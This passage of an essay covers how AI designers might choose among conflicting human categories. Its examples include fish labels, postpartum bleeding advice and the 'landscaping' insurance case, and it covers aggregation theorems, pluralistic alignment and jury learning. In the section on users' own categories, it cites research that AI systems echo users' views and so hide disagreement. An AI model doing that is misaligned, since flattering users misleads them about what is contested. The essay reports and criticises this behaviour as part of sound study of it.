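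This also changes what the students' correlation of 0.93 shows. The correlation was between competences estimated from matches and competences calculated from real scores, and both came from the same forty answers, so a student who guessed well would have done well on both. It therefore shows that the model can recover a test score without the answer key, but not that the same students would score highest on a second test. A designer can check that by splitting the questions into two random halves and seeing whether the same people score highly on both.

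Passing the test for luck doesn't make the scores a measure of knowledge. The minority anglers' lower scores reflect a real difference, and so would the conformist's higher score. But if the spread is no wider than luck would produce, the designer has no reason to give anyone's answers extra weight and may as well count votes.

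## Decide whose categories should govern a given use

Suppose a designer carefully surveys 100 local anglers, a single answer key fits their responses, and 90 of them call the white sucker a garbage fish. To conclude that an assistant should call it one too, the designer needs a further premise, such as that an assistant should talk as most local anglers do. That premise seems reasonable for an app that explains anglers' slang. It's a bad one for a sign on the Menominee reservation, and it's irrelevant to whether suckers eat trout eggs. The survey results are the same in all three cases, so they can't alone determine whether the assistant should use the anglers' category.

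A higher eigenvalue ratio would make the designer more confident about what the anglers think, but it wouldn't give the anglers any more right to decide the sign's wording.

The Aguaruna names of manioc plants have authority because of how languages work, although cases like this can make agreement seem to confer authority by itself. The statistic shows only how people use a name, not which community's language the assistant should speak.

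### The majority's usage

People rely on words having their usual meanings. Someone who reads a warning label or signs a lease can't ask the author what they meant. US judges give much the same reason for reading laws and contracts by their "ordinary meaning". In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables under a tariff law, although botanists class them as fruit, because people eat them with dinner and not as dessert, which importers could know without any botanical training.

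But a majority vote among labellers can discard the answers of the people best placed to judge. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, give the example of hate speech, citing models that disproportionately mislabelled posts in African American English as toxic and others that missed homophobic posts.

A defender of majority usage can reply that deciding what a word means is separate from deciding how to act on it. A platform could use "hate speech" in its ordinary sense and still ask other people which posts to remove. This works when the word only has to be understood, but an automatic filter removes the posts it labels, which leaves no separate decision for other people to make.

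### Experts' usage

The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms when he said "elm", because other people could tell the difference and he relied on them. He called this the *division of linguistic labour*. Similarly, a customer who asks whether a ring is gold wants to know whether it would pass an expert's test, even if they couldn't describe one. So an assistant that defers to experts may be doing what the user intended.

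It's often unclear which experts to defer to. Taxonomists, landscapers and park workers sort the same trees differently, and a biologist, a fishing guide and the owner of a smokehouse all have expert knowledge of suckers. People also don't always adopt experts' distinctions. Putnam notes that "jade" covers two different minerals, and jewellers still call both jade.

One solution is for the AI to defer to experts' categories only where the user would. A forager who learns that his "chanterelles" are a poisonous lookalike will stop calling them chanterelles. Dale, the angler who calls suckers garbage fish, probably won't stop when he learns which family biologists put them in, because he never meant the term to follow biology.

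### The user's own categories

The user usually knows best what the answer is for. A cook who asks for vegetable recipes and mentions tomatoes doesn't need to be told that tomatoes are botanically fruits.

However, an assistant that always adopts the user's categories may also adopt the user's mistakes. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite research finding that AI systems tend to echo users' views where people disagree, which hides the disagreement from the user. An assistant can reduce this problem by using the user's categories to organise the answer but not to choose which facts to include. For example, it can tell Dale that the "garbage fish" in his photograph is good smoked.

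That isn't enough when the mistakes affect other people. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, discuss a manager who asks a language model which applicant is the most "qualified". The word could refer to productivity, leadership or how well someone fits into the team, and the model may pick one of these without mentioning the others. It would be better to ask the manager what "qualified" means for this job, but that would still leave out the applicants, who also have an interest in the answer.

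### The people whom a category affects

In *Epistemic Injustice*, Miranda Fricker (2007) retells the story of Carmita Wood, who worked in a laboratory at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor's sexual advances drove her to quit. She had no name for what had happened, so she gave "personal reasons" when she applied for unemployment benefits, and officials turned her down. She and other women later compared their experiences and settled on the term "sexual harassment". Fricker calls the earlier situation *hermeneutical injustice*. People suffer it when they can't make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because their group has had too little say in forming shared concepts.

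A consensus model could easily have made this worse. Suppose a researcher had given the laboratory's staff a form that asked whether the professor was flirting and had no option for "sexual harassment". Most might have said yes, and the answer key would have recorded "flirting" with high confidence.

Rebecca Mason (2011), in *Two Kinds of Unknowing*, objected that people in Wood's position may understand their experience well enough while everyone else ignores them. Both problems occur, and they need different remedies. Open interviews may help people name an experience they have no words for. If people already have the words, the designer needs to find those people.

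Being affected by a category doesn't make someone right about it. A company that dumps waste in a river has a lot at stake in the definition of pollution. People in the same position also disagree with one another, as the Menominee experts did about spearfishing.

Fazelpour and Fleisher deal with this by distinguishing belonging to a group from having a *standpoint*. On their account, drawn from feminist philosophy, people's social situation affects what they can know, but a standpoint also requires people to work together to examine and resist the way society treats a group. Outsiders can sometimes take part. People who have done this work may recognise things that others miss, such as a compliment that relies on a harmful stereotype.

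So developers who only hire more labellers from a marginalised group may miss the insight and still be confident they have included it. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, civil-society organisations and advocacy groups instead. This is probably better than hiring by demographics, though a company that chooses its own partners can choose ones that agree with it.

### A category revised for its purpose

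All these answers choose among categories that somebody already uses. Sally Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race: (What) Are They? (What) Do We Want Them To Be?*, instead asks what purpose a category should serve and which version of it would serve that purpose best. Her best-known proposal defines a woman, roughly, as someone who is socially subordinated because others see or imagine bodily signs of a female role in reproduction. She intended this definition to help people identify and fight injustice.

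Katharine Jenkins (2016), in *Amelioration and Inclusion*, objected that Haslanger's definition leaves out trans women whom other people don't perceive as female, which is a serious fault in a category meant to serve feminism. Jenkins proposed revising it further, with one concept for a person's social position and another for their identity. So her objection counts against this definition more than against Haslanger's method.

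A more general worry is that revision changes the subject. If Dale asks whether suckers are garbage fish and an assistant tells him that they are "under-utilized", it has arguably answered a different question. Haslanger can reply that a category may serve the same purpose after its boundary changes. In one of her examples, schools address letters to "parents" when they want to reach whoever looks after the child. Changing the word to "caregivers", or using "parents" more broadly, would serve that purpose better.

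"Under-utilized fish" doesn't pass that test as clearly. Dale wants to decide what to keep, while the new term is also meant to get people to eat more suckers, which may be a good aim but isn't his. An assistant that revises a category should therefore explain what it has changed and why, especially if it will give the same answer to millions of people.

### Several accurate classifications

John Dupré argues in *The Disorder of Things* (1993) that people can often use different categories without any of them being mistaken. Botanists long placed garlic and onions in the lily family, along with tulips. That grouping is no use to a cook, who needs to tell garlic from onions but never needs a category containing both garlic and tulips. Yet the botanists and the cook are both responding to real similarities and differences between plants.

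Dupré argues, roughly, that things resemble one another in many real ways, and that which resemblances are worth marking depends on people's purposes, which vary. Several classifications can therefore be equally legitimate, and none is uniquely natural. He calls this view *promiscuous realism*. It applies within science too. "Fish" is not a single branch of the tree of life, because a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a trout. So a zoologist who tells Ishmael that whales aren't fish is partly defending a convention.

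On Dupré's view, interests can select among existing similarities but can't create them. A classification can therefore still fail, despite critics' worry that his view makes every one legitimate, including an astrologer's. The signs of the zodiac are supposed to group people by character, and they fail at that purpose if people born under the same sign have no more in common than anyone else. The category "fish that anglers here seldom keep" succeeds at its more modest purpose.

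In *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds* (2017), David Ludwig uses similar ideas to explain why Indigenous and scientific categories partly match. He argues that some clusters of properties are so stable that people with very different interests all have reason to recognise them. In other cases, people's interests lead them to group things differently. This fits the Wisconsin experts, who recognised the same kinds of fish but grouped them differently.

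In *Overlapping Ontologies and Indigenous Knowledge* (2016), Ludwig argues that overlap makes it worthwhile to combine Indigenous and scientific knowledge, but that such projects often recognise Indigenous knowledge only where scientists find it useful. A fisheries agency might, for instance, record what Menominee fishermen know about spawning sites but leave out the habitat groupings that organise this knowledge and the sacred status of the sturgeon. Ludwig therefore thinks these projects need a political complement, *ontological self-determination*, which gives communities a say over the categories that govern their own affairs.

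Letting a community's categories govern a decision needn't shield its false beliefs from criticism. A community can have the right to manage its fishery by its own categories and still be wrong about how many sturgeon are left, because the number of sturgeon doesn't depend on who has the right to decide.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

Developers often keep disagreement between labellers when a task seems subjective, but average the labels when it seems to have a right answer. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that this is a mistake. Doctors who label clinical data can disagree because they know different things, and so can experts who test an AI system for security risks. In one of their examples, only one evaluator spots a privacy risk, because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with the system's output. Developers who took a majority vote would treat her answer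 as an outlier.

They give several reasons why disagreement can improve knowledge, whatever the subject:

- People with different backgrounds bring different information and tend to make different mistakes.
- People who expect a challenge give better reasons and examine the other side's reasons more closely.
- The fact that informed people disagree is itself a reason to be less confident.

These benefits are largest when a task is complex, uncertain or needs local knowledge, and may be negligible in routine tasks. Fazelpour and Fleisher also say that not every minority view deserves preserving, and they suggest collecting people's reasons as well as their answers. If the evaluator has to write a sentence about the other datasets instead of just ticking a box, the developer can check whether she is right.

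The same considerations affect what a finished system tells its users. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest presenting competing views evenly when they are equally justified, and in proportion to their support when there is a justified consensus. An assistant would then give similar space to both sides of the argument about spearfishing, but wouldn't give a lone doubter's view the same weight as the medical consensus.

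Somebody still has to judge which views are justified, and that can't be done by counting supporters. Fazelpour and Fleisher also deliberately focus on knowledge and set aside political reasons for preserving disagreement. A community may have a right to be heard about a sign on its own land even if the designer would learn nothing new from listening.

### The same questions for three decisions

None of the five candidates seems right for every use. It's more promising to ask what a category is for, whether facts can correct it, who bears the errors, and who has authority over it:

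| | Bleeding after birth | Label for a white sucker | "Landscaping" in an insurance policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Deciding when to get help | Identifying the fish and deciding what to do with it | Settling which risks the insurer took on |
| **Can facts correct it?** | Yes, facts about what happens to women | For the species, yes; for "garbage", only in part | Facts about the contract and about usage can |
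| **Who bears the errors?** | The mother, and then her family | People whose food or customs the label belittles, and the fish | The policyholder or the insurer |
| **Who has authority?** | The mother, over her own care | Biologists over the species name; governments, including tribal ones, over fishing rules | Courts, under state law |

### Advice on bleeding after birth

Medical categories should determine what counts as dangerous bleeding here, even in a place like Matlab, where most people agree on a different definition. The category exists to predict who will die without help, and medical evidence bears directly on that.

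The cost of errors also matters. Let F be the cost of an unnecessary trip to hospital, M the cost of missing a real emergency, and p the probability of an emergency. Going is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M).

If missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, the family should go whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1%. Doctors can help estimate that probability, but they can't establish how bad an unnecessary trip would be for the family, since it may take a month's income or mean leaving other children alone. The calculation should therefore include the family's own account of its situation.

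Local categories are still important for communication, even when an assistant bases its advice on the medical category. A family that believes the womb is cleaning itself may truthfully answer "no" when the assistant asks whether the bleeding is abnormal. It's safer to ask what they can see, such as how fast the blood is soaking through cloths, and to explain the danger in terms they use.

### A label for a fish

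The white sucker's label covers both its species and whether someone may keep it, so different people can have authority over different parts of the label. Biologists' usage is the best choice for the species name because it lets people match a photograph from Wisconsin to a record from Ontario, and because biologists can correct a misidentification. Whether someone may keep the fish depends on the rules for the stretch of water where it was caught, which a tribal government may set.

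Nobody has comparable authority over "garbage fish". Facts can undermine some reasons for using the term, such as a belief that suckers taste bad, but people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which words to use. Dale loses very little if an assistant misses a piece of slang, but if it calls a neighbour's dinner garbage, the neighbour has a fair complaint, and anglers may leave more suckers on the bank. That seems a good enough reason to leave the term out of the default label, even where most anglers use it. The assistant should still understand the term when Dale uses it.

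### "Landscaping" in an insurance contract

James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, set a trampoline into a family's back garden. He dug a pit, built retaining walls around it and put a wooden cap on top. A girl later hit her face on the wood, and her father sued. Snell's insurance covered injuries arising from "landscaping", which the policy didn't define, and the insurer refused to defend him. A trial court consulted dictionary definitions and decided that installing a trampoline wasn't landscaping.

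In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, Judge Branch (2024), writing for the appeals court, upheld the ruling against Snell without deciding what "landscaping" means. Snell's application form had asked whether he built or erected recreational or playground equipment, and he had ticked "No". Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so the court ruled against him even while assuming that "landscaping" was ambiguous and reading it in his favour.

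So even though both sides had argued the case as one about ordinary meaning, usage didn't decide it. The court would have reached the same result even if a perfect survey had found that 60% of Americans would call Snell's work landscaping. Without the application form, the survey would have mattered, but perhaps only as evidence that the term was ambiguous. If so, Snell could have won even with only 40% on his side, because courts commonly read an ambiguous insurance term in the policyholder's favour, since the insurer chose the words.

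### A judge consults chatbots

Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the decision in *Snell* but wrote a separate opinion about how he had struggled with the word "landscaping." He found no clear test in the dictionaries. Requiring natural features would exclude paths and lights, and requiring a decorative purpose would exclude regrading a garden to stop a basement from flooding. The trampoline in the photographs didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why.

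He then had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer covered both practical and decorative changes to land, including paths and fences. When they asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted, ChatGPT's answer was that it could. The answer from Google's Bard was less definite.

Newsom argued mainly that language models may predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing. They are also cheap, and a judge can publish the exact questions and answers. He proposed using them only alongside dictionaries and other tools, and concluded that judges should ask them about a word's general meaning, not the facts of the case.

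He also worried about people whose speech rarely reaches the internet. When he asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described a sled but didn't mention the stocking cap, a sense that his dictionary marks as chiefly Southern and Midland. That sense is local to his court, which hears appeals from Alabama, Florida and Georgia. An "ordinary" meaning is always ordinary to some population, and ChatGPT's answer followed one population's usage although he hadn't specified one.

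### Research on the practice

Later that year, Newsom asked three chatbots about the phrase "physically restrained", ten times each. Repeating a question makes sense because the answers vary. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, report that when Lee and Egbert asked ChatGPT the trampoline question 100 times, 68 answers were a plain yes, 18 were that it could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and 14 were conditional. All 100 answers are samples from one system, so 68% is not an estimate of the share of English speakers who would say yes.

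Waldon and colleagues also showed that a small addition to a question can reverse a model's answer. They asked a small open model whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and it said that it could be. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the model said that it typically isn't. They used only one response to each question, so the test doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

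A larger study, *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes. More than 1,300 Americans had already given their opinions on these disputes, about 30 per dispute. Each model received every dispute in nine wordings that should all lead to the same decision. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, at least one wording changed the decision.

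That figure makes the models look worse than they were. One wording asked whether they *disagreed* that someone was *not* covered, which confuses people too. GPT-4, the best model, gave the same decision in at least eight of the nine wordings for 68 of the 138 disputes. With the plainest wording, its answers accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policyholder was covered. After the researchers used the human data to choose the best cutoff, GPT-4 matched the majority 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

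Some of the remaining errors may come from small survey samples rather than from GPT-4. If 60% of the public would say "covered", a sample of 30 people has about a 10% chance of showing a majority for "not covered". But GPT-4 also made clear mistakes. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub full of paint cracked and damaged her walls, and her policy covered water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, while only 17% of people did.

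These models are now old, and most had little training beyond imitating text and following instructions. Newer ones are probably more consistent, but consistency would answer only part of the criticism. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) distinguishes a *reliability gap*, where small changes alter the result, from an *epistemic gap*, where the method measures the wrong thing. It compares the epistemic gap to surveying people who eat breakfast cereal about the temperature of the sun. A huge, careful survey would give a stable answer, but only about what people believe.

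Researchers could narrow the epistemic gap for ordinary meaning by checking models against surveys of the relevant speakers. If the match were close enough, a chatbot could be a cheap way to estimate majority usage, but it still wouldn't have a judge's authority. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that people accept judicial opinions because the opinions represent reasoning from the legal sources to a conclusion, and that a model can produce persuasive text without that reasoning.

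Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that authority over contested words will pass to the companies that build the models, and away from people who have to justify their decisions. They cite an Iowa school district that was required by state law to find library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to do it. A parent can ask a librarian to defend a decision about a borderline book, but it's harder to know whom to ask about a decision made by ChatGPT. They add that agreement between models could make the problem worse, because it would make one reading look like the only reasonable one.

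Newsom's partial reply is that judges already rely on dictionaries, whose editors are unelected and whose methods few readers know, and that a judge who consults a chatbot still signs the opinion. This is a good defence of using chatbots as evidence, but it's weaker if judges stop looking once they get a fluent answer that fits their first impression.

Waldon and colleagues think judges shouldn't ask chatbots what a legal text means, but could ask them for arguments the judges may have overlooked. This use avoids much of the problem. A bad argument does less damage than a bad verdict because the judge can see what is wrong with it.

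Courts and lawyers haven't settled whether to rely on language models for common knowledge or ordinary meaning. In *Ross v. United States*, according to Lawfare, one judge on the District of Columbia's appeals court rejected ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge, another was optimistic about courts using such models, and a third relied on its answers in a dissent. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* described the models as useful but subject to error and bias.

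Most people who ask an assistant what "landscaping" covers won't be judges. A landscaper who asks before taking a trampoline job doesn't need a prediction of how most Americans would use the word. An assistant would help him more by explaining that the term is disputed, asking what he wrote on his application, and suggesting that he get the insurer's agreement in writing, which Snell's policy allowed.

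## Choose between one merged scheme and several kept apart

Suppose a designer has decided that a fishing guide should use local anglers' categories, but the anglers disagree among themselves. Merging their categories by vote can produce something that isn't a classification.

Dale, Ruth and Walt each sort a brook trout, a white sucker and a carp:

| | Piles |
|---|---|
| **Dale** | trout; sucker and carp |
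| **Ruth** | trout and sucker; carp |
| **Walt** | trout, sucker and carp |

Two of the three put the trout with the sucker, and two put the sucker with the carp, but only Walt puts the trout with the carp. A majority vote would therefore put the sucker in the same pile as both the trout and the carp, but the trout and the carp in different piles, which is impossible. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, use the same pattern of answers to show how majority voting fails. If three people each chose at random among the five ways of sorting three items, this would happen about 14% of the time (18 in 125).

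The designer could put two fish together whenever a chain of majority votes links them. In this example, all three fish end up in one pile, although two of the three anglers separate the trout from the carp. With 44 kinds of fish, a few links could join most of them into one pile.

### What the theorems rule out

Other voting rules don't escape the problem if they meet three conditions:

1. The result is always a proper set of piles, with every item in exactly one.
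2. If everyone puts two items together, so does the result, and if everyone separates them, so does the result. This is *unanimity*.
3. Whether the result joins two items depends only on who joined those two. This is *independence*.

Fishburn and Rubinstein proved in *Aggregation of equivalence relations* (1986) that only one family of rules meets conditions like these. Each rule uses a fixed group of people and joins two items exactly when every member of the group joins them. Kasher and Rubinstein call this an oligarchy. A group of one simply reproduces that person's sort, while any member of a larger group can veto a pairing. If 32 experts each independently have a 95% chance of putting two kinds of sucker together, and all 32 have a veto, the two kinds end up together only 0.95³² ≈ 19% of the time.

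Voting can also go wrong when the categories have names. Suppose the anglers agree that exactly one of three fish is a garbage fish, but Dale picks the white sucker, Ruth the carp and Walt the bullhead. Two of the three anglers reject the label for each fish, so a vote on each fish leaves the category empty, although everyone thinks it has a member.

Kasher and Rubinstein discuss a theorem about this case. If every person and the result must place at least one item inside the category and at least one outside it, the only rules that satisfy unanimity and independence are *dictatorships*, which copy one fixed person whatever the others think. Maniquet and Mongin (2016) proved a similar theorem for three or more categories and at least as many items as categories, where each person and the result must use every category at least once. *Classification aggregation without unanimity* (Cailloux,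 Hervouin and colleagues, 2023) restates their theorem.

Cailloux and colleagues then replaced unanimity with a much weaker condition, that each item could end up in any category under some set of answers. If there are more items than categories, the result still follows one person's answers, though the rule may swap the category names.

*Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) shows that tolerating an occasional empty category doesn't help much in general. A rule that fills every category almost all the time must nearly copy one person, perhaps with the category names swapped, unless it almost always puts some item in the same category, whatever people think. But the proof assumes that people classify at random, independently and with no category favoured. Real anglers nearly all put brook trout and brown trout together, so majority voting may cause trouble less often than the theorem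 suggests.

### Which condition to give up

Kasher and Rubinstein stress that a theorem of this kind doesn't support dictatorship. Anyone who dislikes the conclusion can use the theorem to see which conditions to question.

When categories have names, the ban on empty ones is often the easiest condition to drop. A fishing guide can leave its "garbage fish" category empty. Once categories may be empty, the designer can give each fish its most popular label, with a fixed way of breaking ties, and keep both unanimity and independence. The ban matters more when something depends on each category having a member. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis, 2026) describes public budgeting schemes that reserve money for each category of project. If a category is empty, nobody can spend its budget.

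Dropping independence is also reasonable. Cailloux and colleagues describe a rule that picks the complete classification submitted by the most people. Suppose Dale, Ruth and Walt each name a different garbage fish, and the tie-break favours Dale's answer, the sucker. If Walt then switches from the bullhead to Ruth's answer, the carp, the carp wins with two votes and the sucker loses the label. The sucker's category changes even though nobody changed their mind about it, which violates independence, but the new result seems fairer than the old one. The drawback is that when a designer adds one fish or corrects one answer, unrelated fish may change categories.

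A designer could also let an item have several categories. Fioravanti and colleagues keep independence and add two requirements. An item can receive a category only if somebody proposed it, and at least one supporter's answers must be enough to secure it, whatever everyone else reports. Under the rules that meet all three requirements, each pair of item and category has a fixed group of people, any one of whom can add the category. If the rule must also treat everyone equally, an item gets every category that anybody gave it.

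Giving a fish every tag that at least one labeller chooses protects minority views, but it also lets mistakes through. If each of 100 labellers has an independent 1% chance of accidentally tagging a trout as a garbage fish, the trout has a 63% chance of getting the tag. It would be more sensible to require, say, five supporters for each tag, although a fish whose votes are widely scattered could then end up with no category.

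Finally, membership can come in degrees. *Fuzzy Classification Aggregation* (2024) shows that weighted averages are the only rules that satisfy a suitable set of conditions. With equal weights, a fish that 60 of 100 anglers call garbage belongs to that category to degree 0.6. This avoids dictatorship, but the guide still needs a way to turn 0.6 into advice.

### The median partition

The usual compromise between different sorts is the *median partition*, which gives up independence. For any two sorts, count the pairs of items that one puts together and the other separates. The median partition is the sort with the smallest total count when compared with everybody's. For the three anglers, the counts are:

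| Proposed piles | Dale | Ruth | Walt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dale's | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ruth's | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Walt's | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| All three separate | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Trout and carp; sucker | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The anglers' own sorts tie, so any tie-break will simply choose one angler.

*Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups* (2025) also describes the *center*, which minimises the largest disagreement with any one person. This protects people with unusual views, but it gives a careless sorter as much influence as a thoughtful dissenter. The center doesn't help here either, because four of the five options have a largest disagreement of 2, including the last one, which nobody proposed.

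With more people, ties become less of a problem. Guénoche (2012), in *Sur le consensus en catégorisation libre*, gives a convenient way to score a proposed sort. If m people sorted the items and T of them put a particular pair together, joining that pair adds

T − m/2

to the score. The median partition has the highest total, so a pair counts in favour of a pile if more than half of the people joined it, and against it otherwise.

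Finding the best total can be slow. *A PTAS for the Minimum Consensus Clustering Problem* (2009) proves that a version with a fixed number of piles is NP-hard even for three sorts, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always finds the exact answer. But Guénoche reports that free software could solve problems with up to about 100 items exactly, which is plenty for local fish. For bigger problems, he uses an approximate method:

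1. Start with every item alone, and keep merging the two piles that raise the score most until no merger helps.
2. Move single items to whichever pile they fit best, or leave them alone if they fit none.
3. Swap some items at random, repeat the second step, and keep any improvement.

In simulations, this found the best sort 80% of the time and came very close otherwise.

Guénoche's real example shows that the compromise can lose useful groupings. Seventeen musicians sorted 16 musical extracts, making between 3 and 9 piles each. Their median partition has 11 piles, more than any of them made. It contains three pairs, one group of three and seven extracts on their own. The musicians agreed about a few pairs, but too few agreed on anything larger. A listener looking for similar music would probably find any one musician's sort more useful.

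A minority can also have no influence on the median. If more than half of the people submit the same sort, that sort is the median, whatever the others submit. So if 17 of 32 experts sorted fish in exactly the same way, the other 15 would not affect the median. If the designer then threw away the individual sorts, the result would be a collapse.

The median partition is therefore best when people share most of a scheme and differ on a few categories. Designers can compute one with FreeSortR, a package that Courcoux (2014) describes in *Analysis of free sorting data*. They should first check for separate camps, which they can do with the test in *clustatis_FreeSort* of whether the sorters form more than one cluster.

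### Three kinds of pluralism

If there are separate camps, the designer can keep their schemes apart. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for an AI system to represent people who disagree:

- An *Overton pluralistic* system gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political views that the public considers acceptable.
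- A *steerable* system faithfully takes on a particular perspective when someone specifies it.
- A *distributional* system gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose 60 of 100 local anglers call the white sucker a garbage fish. An Overton pluralistic assistant tells Dale that many anglers throw suckers back and others smoke them. A steerable one can answer as a Menominee fisherman or a trout guide might. A distributional one calls the sucker a garbage fish in 60 of 100 conversations. That would be useful for testing a survey before sending it out, but if Dale wants advice, the answer would depend on luck.

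*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the choice among these from the question of whose judgements the system should match, such as those of everyone, one country or a smaller group. The two choices can be combined. The Menominee experts disagreed strongly about spearfishing, so an assistant asked for Menominee views would do better to describe both sides than to give one "Menominee answer". The paper suggests combining a group with a range of views as an opportunity for future work.

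### A distribution over labels

The simplest way to keep disagreement in a classifier is to train it on *soft labels*. If two of three people tag a photograph as a garbage fish, the target is 2/3. Training then adjusts the model's probability p to reduce

−t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p),

where t is the target. This is smallest when p = t, so the model learns to answer 2/3. With a majority label, t would be 1, and training would push the model towards certainty.

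*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) tested the idea on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether that dialect's comments were sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga then trained language models to predict majority labels, soft labels or each person's own labels. Soft labels barely changed the usual score for matching the majority. They brought the models closer to the labellers' judgments on contested comments, but the models did somewhat worse on comments where all three agreed.

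Neither alternative reliably identified which comments people would disagree about. The small number of labellers may be part of the reason. If 30% of a community would call a comment sexist, three random members will all agree 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37% of the time. The comment's labels in the training data are then unanimous, so a model can hardly learn from them that people disagree about it.

The choice of target can also change which system looks best. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe an earlier contest on sexism in English and Spanish tweets. The team that ranked first at predicting majority labels came 14th to 16th when the organisers compared its output with the full range of labels.

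A distribution doesn't show who disagrees. If the model gives "garbage fish" a probability of 0.5, there may be two communities with firm and opposite views, or one community of people who can't decide. To tell these cases apart, the designer has to keep track of individuals.

### One output for each labeller

A model can share most of its layers between labellers but have a separate output for each. The shared layers learn to read the comment or photograph, and each output learns from one person's labels. The designer can then see that the model predicts Ruth will reject "garbage fish" and Dale will accept it.

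In Bazaid and Zubiaga's experiment, models of this kind matched the majority about as well as models trained on majority labels. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports more worrying evidence. The study tested 15 algorithms for predicting individuals' ratings on 46 collections of English texts, and found that they made larger errors for people who disagreed with others more. It measured each labeller's disagreement as the average share of other people who gave the same text a different rating.

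These are often the people for whom a designer would want separate outputs. Still, the result doesn't prove that the algorithms are bad at learning minority views, because someone who clicks at random will also disagree with others a lot, and nobody could predict that person well. A designer should at least report errors separately for people who often disagree, because the average error can be low even when the model mispredicts most of them.

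With separate outputs, the system also needs a way to combine the answers it predicts for Dale, Ruth and Walt, or to choose between them. It has no output for a new user.

### Jury learning

In *jury learning*, the developer chooses whose predicted judgements count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built such a system for judging whether online comments are toxic. It works as follows:

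1. Train a model to predict each labeller's rating from the comment, the labeller's past ratings and the groups they belong to, much as a film service predicts what a viewer will like.
2. Have the developer fill 12 seats by describing the jurors, such as six women and six men.
3. Draw 100 juries that fit the description, predict every juror's rating, and average the ratings within each jury.
4. Use the median of the 100 averages, and show how often the juries disagreed.

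The researchers used 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. They asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed the designs from 16 moderators. Compared with the original labellers, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On a scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions for the chosen jurors were off by 0.62 on average, while a standard classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction, was off by 1.05.

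The juries changed about 14% of the classifier's decisions on whether a comment was toxic. The affected comments tended to be more divisive, with pairs of labellers disagreeing on them 46% of the time, against 37% for the rest. So the choice of jury matters, though these figures don't show that the new decisions were better.

The Wisconsin fish experts show how much a jury's decision can depend on how many seats each community gets. Suppose a jury of 12 votes on whether a guide should have a "garbage fish" category, and only the experts who used one themselves (12 of the 16 European-Americans and 5 of the 16 Menominee) vote yes. An all-European-American jury would always vote yes, because only four of the 16 would vote no, while an all-Menominee jury would always vote no. With six experts from each community, about 46% of possible juries would vote yes, 24% would vote no and 30% would tie.

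The developer has therefore largely settled the matter before the model predicts anything. Who belongs on the jury depends on who should have authority over the decision, and the method can't determine that. Its advantage is that it makes the choice explicit, whereas a majority label leaves it implicit in who happened to sign up to do the labeling. Gordon and colleagues want companies to publish their jury compositions and let people try out others. They also warn that a platform might blame the jury for decisions that are still the platform's responsibility.

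Jury learning keeps people's views separate until the last step, then merges them. It is closest to steerable pluralism, since the developer steers the result by choosing the jurors. The simulated jurors don't deliberate, so unlike real jurors, they can't persuade one another.

### Answers for a subculture or a user

An assistant can also give different people different answers, either through a prompt that describes the user's community or through a separate model trained for each community. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system by Feng and colleagues, connects a general language model to several community models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that another model can summarise their outputs in one answer that covers several perspectives. To match a whole population instead, the system can weight each community by its size, as *Distributional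 Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes.

Developers can also adapt a model to individuals. In post-training, a *reward model* scores possible answers, and a personalised one scores them as a particular user or group would. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), such methods can work with very little information about the user. A model such as iDLC-CCT could predict how each subculture would rate a new fish.

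Checking only a model's final answers can make steering look more successful than it was. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed an organisation's way of making decisions. In one domain, models had similar accuracy on the final answers even though they differed greatly in how well they followed it. An assistant might likewise agree with Menominee anglers about 20 common fish without grouping any of them by habitat, as the anglers do, and then give bad advice about the 21st. Testers should therefore include contested cases and examine the reasons as well as the answers.

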